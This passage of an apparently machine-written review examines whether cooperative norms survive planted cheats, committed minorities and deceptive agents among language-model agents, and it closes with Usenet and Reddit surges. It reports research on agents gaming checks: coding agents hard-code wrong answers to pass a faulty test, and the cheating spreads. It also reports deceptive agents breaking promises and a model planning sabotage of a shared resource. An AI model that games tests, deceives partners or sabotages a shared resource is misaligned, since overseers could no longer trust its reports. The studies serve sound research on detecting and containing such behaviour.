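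A norm of leaving half the fish in the lake can therefore survive a cheating agent that would destroy a norm of taking 10 tons each. But the cheating agent would earn three times as much as the others, which could lead them to copy it. If two agents cheated this way, the others would have to stop fishing to leave half the fish in the lake.

In a fishing game, *Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026) found that one greedy outsider emptied the stock within two or three rounds, and that social pressure did not prevent it. When a majority vote could immediately return an offender's catch to the lake, outcomes improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, in tests with eight random seeds. Expelling the outsider or returning the fish later worked less well.

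The way fish stocks grow probably explains this. If four fishers take 10 tons each from a full lake and an outsider takes 50, 10 tons remain.

| Response | Stock at the start of later months, if the four keep taking 10 tons each |
|---|---|
| Return the 50 tons at once | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Return them a month later | 70, 60, 40, 0 |
| Expel the outsider but return nothing | 20, 0, 0, 0 |

The first row assumes that the outsider takes no more fish than it has to give back. Four fishers who take 10 tons each need at least 80 tons in the lake at the start of a month to keep the stock from shrinking. Expulsion prevents further overfishing but leaves the lake far below 80 tons. Late restitution returns the fish but not the growth they would have produced in the meantime. In either case, the four could still save the lake by fishing less, and agents that adjusted quickly enough might not need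 restitution.

This kind of enforcement also depends on who votes. The experiment planted only one outsider, whom the majority could overrule. If most agents were greedy, they could vote against restitution or even use it against the cooperators.

Enforcement may also have to continue after cooperation seems secure. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents a shared-resource game in which language-model agents can punish one another and vote on a common rule. The researchers first checked the design with ten simple agents that followed fixed rules and copied higher earners. Cooperation among these agents faded after they switched off punishment in round 15.

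### Replacing agents between generations

Unlike the fishing games, where failing agents stayed in the group, evolutionary tournaments replace agents that do badly with copies of those that do well. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with 24 agents, two for each of 12 strategies. Ten strategies were simple programs such as tit-for-tat, and the other two were language models from OpenAI and Google. All the agents played one another in each of five phases, and selection changed the number of agents using each strategy between phases. The language models saw only their current match, so they could not learn from earlier ones.

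Payne and Alloui-Cros ran one tournament in which they repeatedly returned an agent that chose at random to the population. They report that this population was more stable than those in two ordinary tournaments with the same 10% chance of a match ending after each round. They measured change as the square root of the sum of squared differences in each strategy's number of copies. The table shows this measure for the first and last phases, along with how many of the 24 places went to a different strategy.

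| Models | Chance of a match ending each round | Distance from first to last phase | Places that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10% | 6.5 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 6.0 | 6 |
| The same, with random agents reintroduced | 10% | 4.9 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25% | 1.4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 0 | 0 |
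| GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 16.5 | 20 |

The tournament with reintroduced agents looks more stable than the two ordinary ones when measured by distance, but it falls between them in the number of places that changed. It was also hardly more disturbed than they were. Random agents filled two places in the first phase and one in each of the other four, six in total. They also filled six places over the five phases of the ordinary tournament with the same models, because selection did not eliminate them until the last phase. Each tournament also ran only once, so the result is very weak evidence that a population can tolerate steady replacement.

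Changing the chance of meeting again had a much larger effect. With these payoffs (*g* = 1 and *l* = 0.5), the formula for the repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a tipping threshold of about 6% conditional cooperators when each round has a 10% chance of ending the match, and 20% when the chance is 25%. At 75%, no share of conditional cooperators is large enough. In the 75% tournament, the Gemini agents cooperated in only 2% of their moves and grew from 2 copies to 16, while the OpenAI agents cooperated in 96% and died out.

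Selection also removed random agents from a smaller tournament with three language models. It began with four copies each of Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a program that tried to infer its partner's strategy, and the random agent. No random agents remained by the fourth phase, and the three models cooperated in 93 to 96% of their moves over the whole tournament. Agents that behave erratically do little lasting damage if they earn less than others and selection can remove them.

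*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* followed selection for much longer, over 100 generations of 50 GPT-4o agents. Each agent played the repeated prisoner's dilemma according to a strategy written in English, French or Hindi. The researchers copied some strategies into the next generation and altered others, while the model stayed the same. Cooperation persisted in all three languages and on every network tested, despite the continual alterations.

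Cooperation was highest on scale-free networks, where a few agents have many links and most have few. It fluctuated widely when every agent was linked to every other, or when all links ran through one central agent. Strategies were most volatile when the instructions were in French, and they drifted towards defection when the instructions were in Hindi. A norm's stability can therefore depend on the language of the instructions, a factor that none of the mathematical models described earlier includes.

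### Deceptive invaders with and without messages

Planted defectors can do more damage if they can lie. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (November 2026), Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube gave each agent one of three characters. Neutral agents tried to maximise their own payoff, benevolent agents avoided taking advantage of others, and deceptive agents misled others for their own benefit. All ran on Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model. Each pairing played the repeated prisoner's dilemma 15 times with messages and 15 times without. Every game lasted 30 rounds, and 10% of moves were switched to the opposite of what the agent chose.

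Messages helped honest agents recover from these errors. After both players had defected, a neutral agent returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. If those chances stay constant, messages cut the average wait for an agent to cooperate again from about 11 rounds to 4.5. An error affects at least one of the two players about once every five rounds, so pairs without messages often suffered another error before they had recovered from the last. Messages gave pairs a better chance of recovering before the next error.

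Deceptive agents used the same messages to promise cooperation, and broke 84% of those promises. Breaking promises gained them little in two-player games, because a partner could respond by defecting. With messages, deceptive agents earned an average of 1.69 per round against neutral agents and 1.63 against benevolent ones. Neutral agents earned 2.33 with each other, and benevolent agents earned 1.90.

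Tirapongprasert and colleagues used these payoffs to calculate how a large population would evolve if types with above-average earnings became more common. They repeated the calculation 2,000 times, each time with a new random sample from the games. Without messages, a population of only deceptive agents was stable in 26% of the calculations. With messages, deceptive agents always died out, and a benevolent population was stable in 70%.

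This invasion was calculated rather than observed, and no population of agents actually changed. The calculation also assumed that payoffs would stay the same as the population evolved. Although benevolent agents succeeded, they cooperated in only about a third of rounds even with messages, and they earned less with one another than neutral agents did.

Messages had the opposite effect in groups of four. In each round of this game, every agent chose between harvesting apples for itself and cleaning up waste that would otherwise reduce everyone's harvest. At least two agents had to clean in a typical round to keep the waste from building up.

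| Group | Deceptive agent's earnings per round | Each other agent's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Three benevolent agents, silent | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| Three benevolent agents, with messages | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| Three neutral agents, silent | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| Three neutral agents, with messages | 7.87 | 1.21 |

When agents could exchange messages, the deceptive agent had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The other agents cleaned more often than they did without messages, so the group's total harvest rose. But the deceptive agent gained more than the whole increase, so the others earned less than they did without messages. A researcher who measured only the state of the resource would have concluded that communication had made the group more resilient.

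The difference between the two games fits the theory of targeted punishment. A player in a pair can stop cooperating with a liar without hurting anyone else. In the four-player game, agents could punish the deceiver only by cleaning less, which would have reduced everyone's harvest. That game had no votes, fines or restitution, any of which might have made messages less useful to a liar.

### Random agents and steadfast cooperators

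Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, replaced 20% of the agents in two large networks with agents that chose at random rather than acting selfishly or deceptively. The remaining agents ran on Llama 4. One network had 625 agents with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 agents with 2 to 16 neighbours each. The agents saw what their neighbours had done and earned in the previous round, but they did not evolve.

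Cooperation fell quickly and then levelled off, with or without the random agents. This is weak evidence of resilience, because random agents were hardly a threat to such populations. In the fixed networks, Llama 4 agents cooperated only 29 to 31% of the time by themselves, while a random agent cooperates half the time. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random ones would therefore raise average cooperation by about four percentage points even if the other agents didn't change their behaviour. The researchers were testing whether random agents made the results more like those of a human experiment. A better test of whether a cooperative norm can survive random agents would add them to a population that cooperates most of the time.

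Steadfast cooperators seem to have stopped cooperation from unravelling in the month-long experiment with people. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tried to reproduce this effect with groups of five language-model agents. Every pair in a group played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, then began a new series with anonymous partners. The agents saw a summary of earlier series, so they could adapt without any change to the model. The researchers told none, two or all of the agents to be steadfast, which meant cooperating by default, retaliating only briefly and not exploiting the final rounds.

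The table shows how the cooperation rate of the ordinary agents changed when two of the five were steadfast.

| Model | Type | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning | +14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Reasoning | +12 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Reasoning | +1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | −9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | −12 |

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, while instruction-tuned models usually answer more directly. Partners that kept cooperating made two of the reasoning models more cooperative but both instruction-tuned models less cooperative. Adding such partners could therefore strengthen a cooperative norm in one population and weaken it in another.

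The gains may not have spread through the group. With two steadfast agents among five, an ordinary agent played half its matches against a steadfast partner, and it could have cooperated more only in those matches. The steadfast agents also cooperated less in mixed groups than in groups where all five were steadfast, by 4 to 24 percentage points depending on the model. They were less committed than the simulated cooperators in the human study, which never gave up.

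In a separate test, Jung and colleagues had each model play 30-round games against programs that were either generous or exploitative. Qwen3 cooperated 53 percentage points more with the generous programs. The difference rose to 80 points after a one-sentence reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total score. Llama 3.1 cooperated slightly more with the exploitative programs, and the reminder did not help. A group of agents like Llama 3.1 would struggle to maintain a cooperative norm against defectors, because a defector would lose little by continuing to defect.

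### Whether the results apply to newer models

Most of these experiments used models far behind the best available by late 2026. Even the November 2026 study of deceptive invaders used Gemma 3, a model from the previous year, so recent results may not apply to the newest models.

Studies that compared models suggest that some results will change with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, both recent at the time of the restitution study, partly restrained the greedy outsider through conversation alone, which other models could not do. The finding that social pressure fails may therefore already be out of date. In the GovSim tests, however, when one agent was uncooperative, the resource lasted only slightly longer with GPT-5-mini than with GPT-4.1-mini, and the difference was well within the variation between runs.

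More capable models may also be quicker to defect when defection gives a higher payoff. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated more than its predecessor in long matches but almost never cooperated in short ones. The players' incentives therefore matter more. If newer agents judge their interests accurately, the tipping-threshold formula should predict their behaviour better than it predicted GPT-4o mini's, since that model kept cooperating even when cooperation could not benefit it.

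Some findings do not depend much on the model. A lake whose fish stock has fallen below its threshold needs a smaller catch or more fish. An agent that can punish a liar only by hurting the whole group faces the same problem however intelligent it is. The survival times and cooperation rates are much less likely to carry over to other models, since they varied widely even between models of the same period.

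More capable models would also be better at sabotage. In the GovSim tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 planned the attacks on groups that mostly ran on weaker models, so the short survival times may partly reflect this difference in capability. Repeating the experiment with the same advanced model on both sides would show whether newer agents have improved at protecting a shared resource or only at exploiting one.

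## Experiments that plant a committed minority or a cheat among language-model agents

In the human naming experiment, a committed minority of about 25% overturned an established name. When researchers repeated the experiment with language-model agents, the share needed varied far more. Other researchers have planted a cheat among programming agents that can see one another's code. These experiments are more relevant to cooperative norms, because a cheat gains something that rule-followers do not.

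### Overturning a naming convention

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) paired agents at random, usually in populations of 24. Both agents chose a name, and each gained 100 points if the names matched or lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a larger group. With ten names to choose from, populations settled on a single name within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested.

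The names were single letters, so none had an obvious advantage. When the only options were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose each about half the time, yet all 40 of their populations settled on M. The bias came from how agents responded to failure. Agents that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. An agent's first choice is therefore a poor guide to which convention its group will adopt.

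To test how stable each convention was, the researchers gave every agent a memory of complete agreement on one name, then introduced committed agents that always used the other.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
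| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In three of the four models, M was harder to overturn and was also the name that populations tended to choose on their own. Claude populations had the weakest preference, choosing M in 26 of 40 runs. Their threshold of 21% is close to the 17% that the earlier memory model gives for agents who remember five names and prefer neither option. M was much harder to overturn in Llama 2 populations, where it survived even when 15 of the 24 agents were committed to Q and about two thirds of an ordinary agent's partners therefore used Q.

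Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the convention Q even without committed agents, although every agent's memory contained only Q. Unanimous agreement therefore doesn't show that a convention could survive a disturbance.

Differences in set-up may explain some of the range from 2% to 67%. The 2% figure comes from three runs with agents that remembered only three interactions, while the figures for the other models come from ten runs each with agents that remembered five.

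### When the committed agents leave

The committed agents in that experiment never left, but De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) removed theirs in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, which makes it possible to distinguish a collapse from a temporary dip. They told each of 50 agents, one at a time, what all the others thought, then asked which of two opinions it supported. The agents had no memory and earned nothing for agreeing.

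The outcome depended on the topic. A group of Gemma 3 agents discussing gender self-identification and biological sex classification changed sides when 35 stubborn agents joined, and did not change back after those agents left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect.

Let *m* be the share of agents who support opinion A minus the share who support B. De Marzo and colleagues found that an agent chooses A with a probability of about

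½{1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]},

where β measures conformity and *h* the model's own preference for A. (β was a rate of copying in the infection model.) A large group can stay stuck on the opinion it would not have chosen by itself if β is above 1 and the size of *h* is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

With β = 2, this limit is 0.27. Among about 100 pairs of opinions, more than 60% fell within the limit for Gemma 3, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT.

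The researchers did not test how long stubborn agents must stay or how often they could return, but the formula allows an estimate. Suppose β is 2, the model has no preference, and 35 stubborn agents join for every 50 ordinary ones in a large population. If each agent reconsiders once per round on average, the stubborn agents need to stay only about 1.4 rounds to change the outcome permanently. If they leave after one round each time, the original opinion survives repeated visits as long as about four rounds separate them. A small population would need longer gaps, because chance could push it over the threshold.

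### Committed agents in a network

The agents in these experiments could all meet or see one another. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) instead placed agents in networks where most had only a few contacts (*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*).

Their agents are simulated from a table of language models' recorded choices, not run as live models. The table, from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), gives the probability that each of four older models would choose either of two words after every possible history of five interactions. Each agent looks up its own history and chooses a word at random with the recorded probabilities. This took little enough computation to simulate up to 100,000 agents forming a convention, although the tests with committed agents used 10,000.

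In the most uneven network, about half the agents had four or five contacts, while the best-connected 2.5% had 55 on average. The table gives the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention, and its last column gives the share of all connections those agents held, calculated from the distribution of contacts.

| Position of the committed agents | Share of agents needed | Approximate share of connections |
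|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents (hubs) | 3% | 16% |
| Random | 16% | 16% |
| Poorly connected agents | 35% | 17% |

The simulation repeatedly picks a connection at random and lets the two agents at its ends interact, so an agent with ten times as many contacts takes part in ten times as many interactions. The committed agents needed about a sixth of all connections, wherever they were placed. In a more even network, the share of agents needed ranged from 6% to 15% depending on their position, but this works out to about 13% of connections in every case. Hubs therefore seem dangerous because they interact more often, not because each interaction is more persuasive. Limiting how many interactions any one agent can have would remove most of this advantage.

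The models still differed widely when the committed agents were placed at random. In the next table, the preferred word is the one a population tends to choose when everyone can meet.

| Model | Preferred word, everyone connected | Preferred word, four contacts each | Other word, everyone connected | Other word, four contacts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
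| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% | 23% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% | 26% | 10% |

For three of the models, but not Llama 3.1, conventions were easier to overturn when agents had only four contacts, so a test in which any two agents can meet may overestimate a convention's stability. The medians exclude some Llama conventions that collapsed without any committed agents. When committed agents filled the poorly connected positions first, a few conventions changed only when every agent was committed to the alternative.

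All these figures describe conventions, from which nobody gains by deviating alone.

### One accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes programming experiments in which agents could benefit from cheating. Agents had to write code that would be run against a set of tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the faulty test. A cheating agent broke the instructions to make the test pass, for example by writing in the wrong answer.

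An agent that broke the rule could get its work accepted when honest work would fail. But this is not a full social dilemma, because one agent's cheating did not make the others worse off, and the rule came from the instructions rather than from the agents.

In most of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each submission. Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in this record, testing 78 agents of each model at each number.

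| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first example had by far the largest effect, so this kind of cheating did not need a critical mass.

When no accepted cheats were in view, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna's agents cheated, but only 7% did in an earlier test where they worked alone. Most of the difference seems to come from one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 who had neither the sentence nor any examples.

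### Rejecting the cheat and warning others

Vaid suggests that agents copy an accepted cheat because its acceptance may look like permission and because the code shows them how to pass a test that honest work cannot pass.

The labels affected how often agents copied a cheat, which supports the first explanation. GPT-5.6 Luna agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, but only 68% of the time when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat. Most still copied it, which suggests that the method also mattered. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one also cheated. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

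Warnings from honest teammates greatly reduced cheating if they came before the cheat was marked as accepted. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Marking the cheat as accepted undid most of this protection. In a separate test with identical warnings, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled and 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

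The form of the warning mattered too. A message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84, but a note that an honest agent had left above its own code in the record made almost no difference. Advance warning also helped in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), where ideas that agents passed to one another did not spread to agents explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

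### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose. The record did not show whether the system had accepted any of the code.

On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds. Each figure seems to come from about four networks. Each condition had hundreds of agents, but agents in a network influence one another, so the comparison is less certain than it would be if they acted independently.

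The planted cheater cannot have directly caused most of the early cheating. It had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 free agents, while 11% cheated in the first round. Seeing honest code fail may have prompted some of the others to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. Cheating also arose without a planted cheater in a group of 100 agents described in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

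On a second problem, all 3,055 agents counted followed the rule. They almost certainly belonged to four separate networks and had no earlier cheating to recover from, so the result does not show a return to honesty. Each agent worked on only one problem, and Vaid counts an agent again in each of four rounds. Four networks of 191 free agents would therefore give a count of 3,056, and all 12 networks would give 9,168, one more than the reported total of 9,167.

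The planted cheater had no visible effect on one of the two problems, so the 30% figure may be a poor guide to how far cheating would spread on a typical problem. The figure also doesn't measure collapse, because the planted cheater never stopped and the experiment ended while cheating was still increasing.

### Whether cheating outlasts its cause

Vaid gave agents two problems in the same conversation, the second with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record on the first. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

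The carry-over came mostly from the conversation itself, since the underlying model did not change. Restarting agents between tasks could remove bad habits in the same way as rapid turnover of members. But if the shared record still contained the cheat, the restarted agents could learn it again.

Cheating sometimes continued among agents that never saw code from the models that introduced it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models to exploit a programming test, then showed their code to other models. In one experiment, each agent saw code from the previous agent in a chain, and only the first saw code from the trained models. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheating. On tasks where the model solved at most half of the problems honestly, cheating persisted in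 several chains. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, one kind of cheat became more common at every number of examples tested. Comments justifying the cheat also became more frequent and more persuasive along these chains.

On the hard tasks, cheating continued without the agent that had introduced it, which is something like a collapse under the definition used for cooperative norms. A group that behaves well on easy tasks may therefore be much less resilient when honest work often fails.

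### Conflicting results for the same companies' models

In Vaid's experiments, seeing an accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Hu and colleagues found almost the reverse for earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models. The table shows how often models cheated after seeing different numbers of examples from one of the trained cheats.

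| Model | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 74% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 16% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 73% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The two studies tested different Claude models, so Opus 5.5 may behave better than its predecessors. The tasks also differed. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule and could stop and report the problem. The cheat in this table was a configuration file that changed how the system reported test results, and Hu and colleagues suggest that agents may have mistaken it for part of the ordinary test setup. Claude Opus 4.7 copied a cruder cheat, which ended the test program early, only 15 to 19% of the time.

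GPT-5.5's low cheating rates rose once it received feedback. Of the tasks where its first attempt failed, it went on to cheat on 15% after seeing three examples and on 25% after seeing ten. A model that ignores a cheat at first may still use it when honest attempts fail, so testing only one attempt per task can underestimate how far cheating would spread.

### Why these rates do not give a reproduction number

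In Vaid's networks, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of other agents. Each agent had six neighbours, but multiplying six by 44% to get 2.6 would overestimate how many new cheats each cheat led to. About a quarter of the agents were planted and could not change their behaviour. Some of the others had several cheating neighbours, so the same new cheat would be counted more than once.

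The growth of cheating doesn't give a reliable estimate of the reproduction number either, because the result depends on how long agents keep cheating. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, or about 40% per round. In the simplest infection model, that growth implies a reproduction number of 1.4 if each agent cheats for only one round, but 3 if agents cheat for five rounds on average.

Similar growth could occur without copying. If 11% of the remaining honest agents started cheating in each round and never stopped, the share of cheating agents would be 11%, 21%, 30% and then 37%. Vaid's other experiments show that copying happens, but calculating a reproduction number also requires knowing how long agents keep cheating and how many would have cheated anyway.

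Hu and colleagues derive a formula that makes some of the missing information explicit. Suppose that each agent sees *k* pieces of code that passed the tests, chosen at random, and that a small share *x* of such code cheats. The chance of seeing one cheat is then about *kx*. If an agent that sees one cheat copies it with probability θ, new cheats appear at a rate of *kx*θ per attempt. Honest code passes at a rate of *u* per attempt, so the share of cheats in the next round is about *kx*θ/*u*, and the reproduction number is

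*R* = *k*θ/*u*.

The same tendency to copy can therefore lead to opposite outcomes. If agents see five examples and copy a single cheat 10% of the time, *R* is about 0.6 when honest attempts pass 80% of the time and 2 when they pass 25%. The formula does not apply to Vaid's tasks, where *u* was zero because no honest solution could pass the faulty test.

It also shows how an overly strict reviewer could do harm. If *R* is 2 and a reviewer blocks 60% of cheats before other agents see them, *R* falls to 0.8 and cheating dies out. But if the reviewer also wrongly rejects 30% of honest solutions, *R* is about 1.1, and cheating spreads again because agents have fewer honest examples to copy. Most of the AI reviewers that Hu and colleagues tested blocked the majority of cheats, but even the best at catching them rejected some honest work.

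## What has been observed in open online systems and AI agent groups

Open online systems face disruptions that few experimenters could arrange on the same scale, such as two million people joining one community within a year. But researchers can't observe how that community would have fared without the newcomers, and communities that broke up early left little to study. Groups of AI agents have begun to provide similar observations, and their behaviour can change within minutes.

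### Usenet's September intakes

Usenet was a network of discussion groups, popular at universities in the 1980s and early 1990s. Regular users expected others to format their posts properly and not to ask questions the group had already answered. This was a cooperative norm, though a minor one, because a newcomer who ignored it saved a little effort but inconvenienced every reader.

Each September, a new class of students gained access to Usenet and broke the rules of its discussion groups. Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017), in *Better When It Was Smaller?*, recount that the students either learned the rules or left, and the groups returned to normal. From late 1993, internet providers brought in newcomers all year round, and regular users complained of a September that never ended. In the usual account, the groups could recover from a yearly influx of newcomers but not from a continuous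 one.

The missing pause cannot be the whole explanation, because spreading out the same number of arrivals makes them easier to absorb. Suppose 300 students join a group every September, and each month half of the remaining rule-breakers learn the rules or leave. Almost none are still breaking the rules a year later. If the same 300 people arrive at a steady 25 a month, the group never has more than 50 rule-breakers at once. This matches the earlier model of a norm, in which small, frequent losses did less harm than large, rare ones.

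Keeping 300 rule-breakers in the group permanently would require arrivals to rise sixfold, to 150 a month, or newcomers to take eight times as long to learn. Both changes could have happened together, because people learn customs more slowly when most of the posts they see come from other newcomers. The example also leaves out that regular users may have needed the quiet months to regain their patience.

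The evidence for the Usenet story is mostly recollection. According to Driscoll's *Do we misremember Eternal September?*, the provider America Online connected its customers to Usenet on 28 February 1994. Lin and colleagues repeat a widespread version in which it caused the flood of new users by doing so in September 1993. A user had already joked in January 1994 that September 1993 would go down in history as the September that never ended, and nobody in that discussion mentioned America Online.

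Posts from the time show that regular users were annoyed, but not how often newcomers broke the rules or whether the rate ever fell again. Some violations were not caused by ignorance of the rules. Driscoll notes that America Online's software did not display new posts immediately, so some customers posted the same message repeatedly. Even customers who knew the rules could have kept breaking them this way until the company changed its software.

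Usenet was also hostile to outsiders before the flood, and many newcomers later formed communities elsewhere on the web. When regulars drive newcomers away with insults, the old norm recovers, but the community may lose people who would have learned to follow it.

### Communities that absorbed a surge

Reddit, a website made up of thousands of communities, provides better data. In 2013 and 2014, its administrators added several communities to those that every new user joined automatically. One was NoSleep, where people post horror stories and readers must treat the stories as true. Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016) interviewed 12 NoSleep participants for *Surviving an "Eternal September"*. A reader who asks whether a story happened satisfies their own curiosity but spoils the illusion for everyone else.

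NoSleep had about 240,000 subscribers when it joined the list on 7 May 2014. That number doubled in less than a month and passed 2 million within a year, according to *Surviving an “Eternal September”*, the Community Data Science Collective's blog summary of the research. Yet the interviewees described no large departure of writers or moderators and no major change in the community's character.

Kiene and colleagues attribute this to moderators, ordinary members and software working together. Moderators enforced the rules strictly and coordinated their decisions in a private forum. Members hid comments that broke the rules by voting them down. The software flagged obvious violations, displayed a reminder in the empty comment box and limited each writer to one story a day.

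These measures correspond to different parts of the models described earlier. A reminder helps newcomers learn faster, which shortens recovery. A daily limit caps the disruption any one newcomer can cause. Hiding a bad comment reduces the reproduction number of rule-breaking because fewer people see the comment and copy it.

The norm also changed during the surge. Moderators tightened the rule that stories must be believable and banned supernatural ones, which annoyed experienced writers. One interviewee now wrote less often because of the stricter rules. NoSleep kept its readers in character partly by restricting its writers, so it did not fully return to its earlier state.

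The choice of interviewees may have made the outcome look better than it was. Only one of the 12 described himself as a former member, and four were moderators, who had reason to think that moderation worked. Kiene and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of former members and present their explanation as something for others to test.

Lin and colleagues examined more than 45 million comments from ten communities on the list, including NoSleep. They compared the year before each community's surge with a six-month transition and the year after that. The average comment score (votes for minus votes against) fell by 0.35 points during the transition, then rose to 0.30 points above its original level. Complaints about bad posts became slightly rarer, and the topics people discussed did not become more like those on the rest of Reddit.

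Scores are a doubtful measure of a norm, so this apparent dip and full recovery may not show that the norm itself recovered. Growth in the number of voters can hide falling approval. If seven of ten voters approve of a comment and three disapprove, it scores 4. If 13 of 20 approve and seven disapprove, it scores 6, even though approval has fallen from 70% to 65%. The voters also changed. Lin and colleagues did not separate old members from new ones, and they point out that newcomers may have outvoted dissatisfied regulars.

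The comparison also lacks a firm baseline. Lin and colleagues looked at similar communities that Reddit had not added to the list, and in one of them, Facepalm, scores rose steadily with no major dips. If scores in the ten communities would have risen anyway, the surge could have left them lower than otherwise, even though they returned to slightly above the old level.

Subscriber numbers exaggerate the disturbance too, because many subscribers never post. After an initial jump, the number of people commenting in NoSleep each month grew by only 8% over the following year. To explain such patterns, Lin and colleagues suggest a simple equation for the number of people active each month:

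*M*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *p*)*M*ₜ + *c*,

where *p* is the share of active members who leave each month and *c* is the number of newcomers. Membership settles at *c*/*p*. Newcomers then make up a share *p* of the community, however many of them arrive.

The equation therefore gives a reason why the dip might be temporary even if newcomers keep arriving at the higher rate. Suppose a community has 10,000 active members, and each month a fifth of them leave and 2,000 people join, so 20% of members are new. If arrivals rise to 10,000 a month and stay there, the share of newcomers jumps to 56%, then falls to 41%, 34%, 30%, 27% and 25% over the next five months as earlier arrivals become established members.

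This assumes that newcomers are no more likely to leave than anyone else. If most of them leave within weeks, the community stays full of beginners. Retention could partly explain why some communities absorb a constant stream of newcomers and others do not, but testing this would require data on individual members.

In months when a community deleted more than about 10% of its comments, its average score was 0.61 points higher than in its other months, after adjusting for the phase of the surge. Moderation may have improved conduct, or it may have removed bad comments before they collected many downvotes.

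In the Community Data Science Collective's *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an “Eternal September”*, Kiene and Hill welcome these results as support for their explanation. But all ten communities had Reddit's voting system, so the results cannot show whether any of them would have coped without it.

The ten recoveries also do not show that recovery is typical. Reddit's administrators chose which communities to promote, and Lin and colleagues then chose ten popular ones from the list. If 40 of 100 communities had collapsed after a surge, a researcher who later sampled only popular ones might have found that every community in the sample had recovered.

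### File sharing with many free riders

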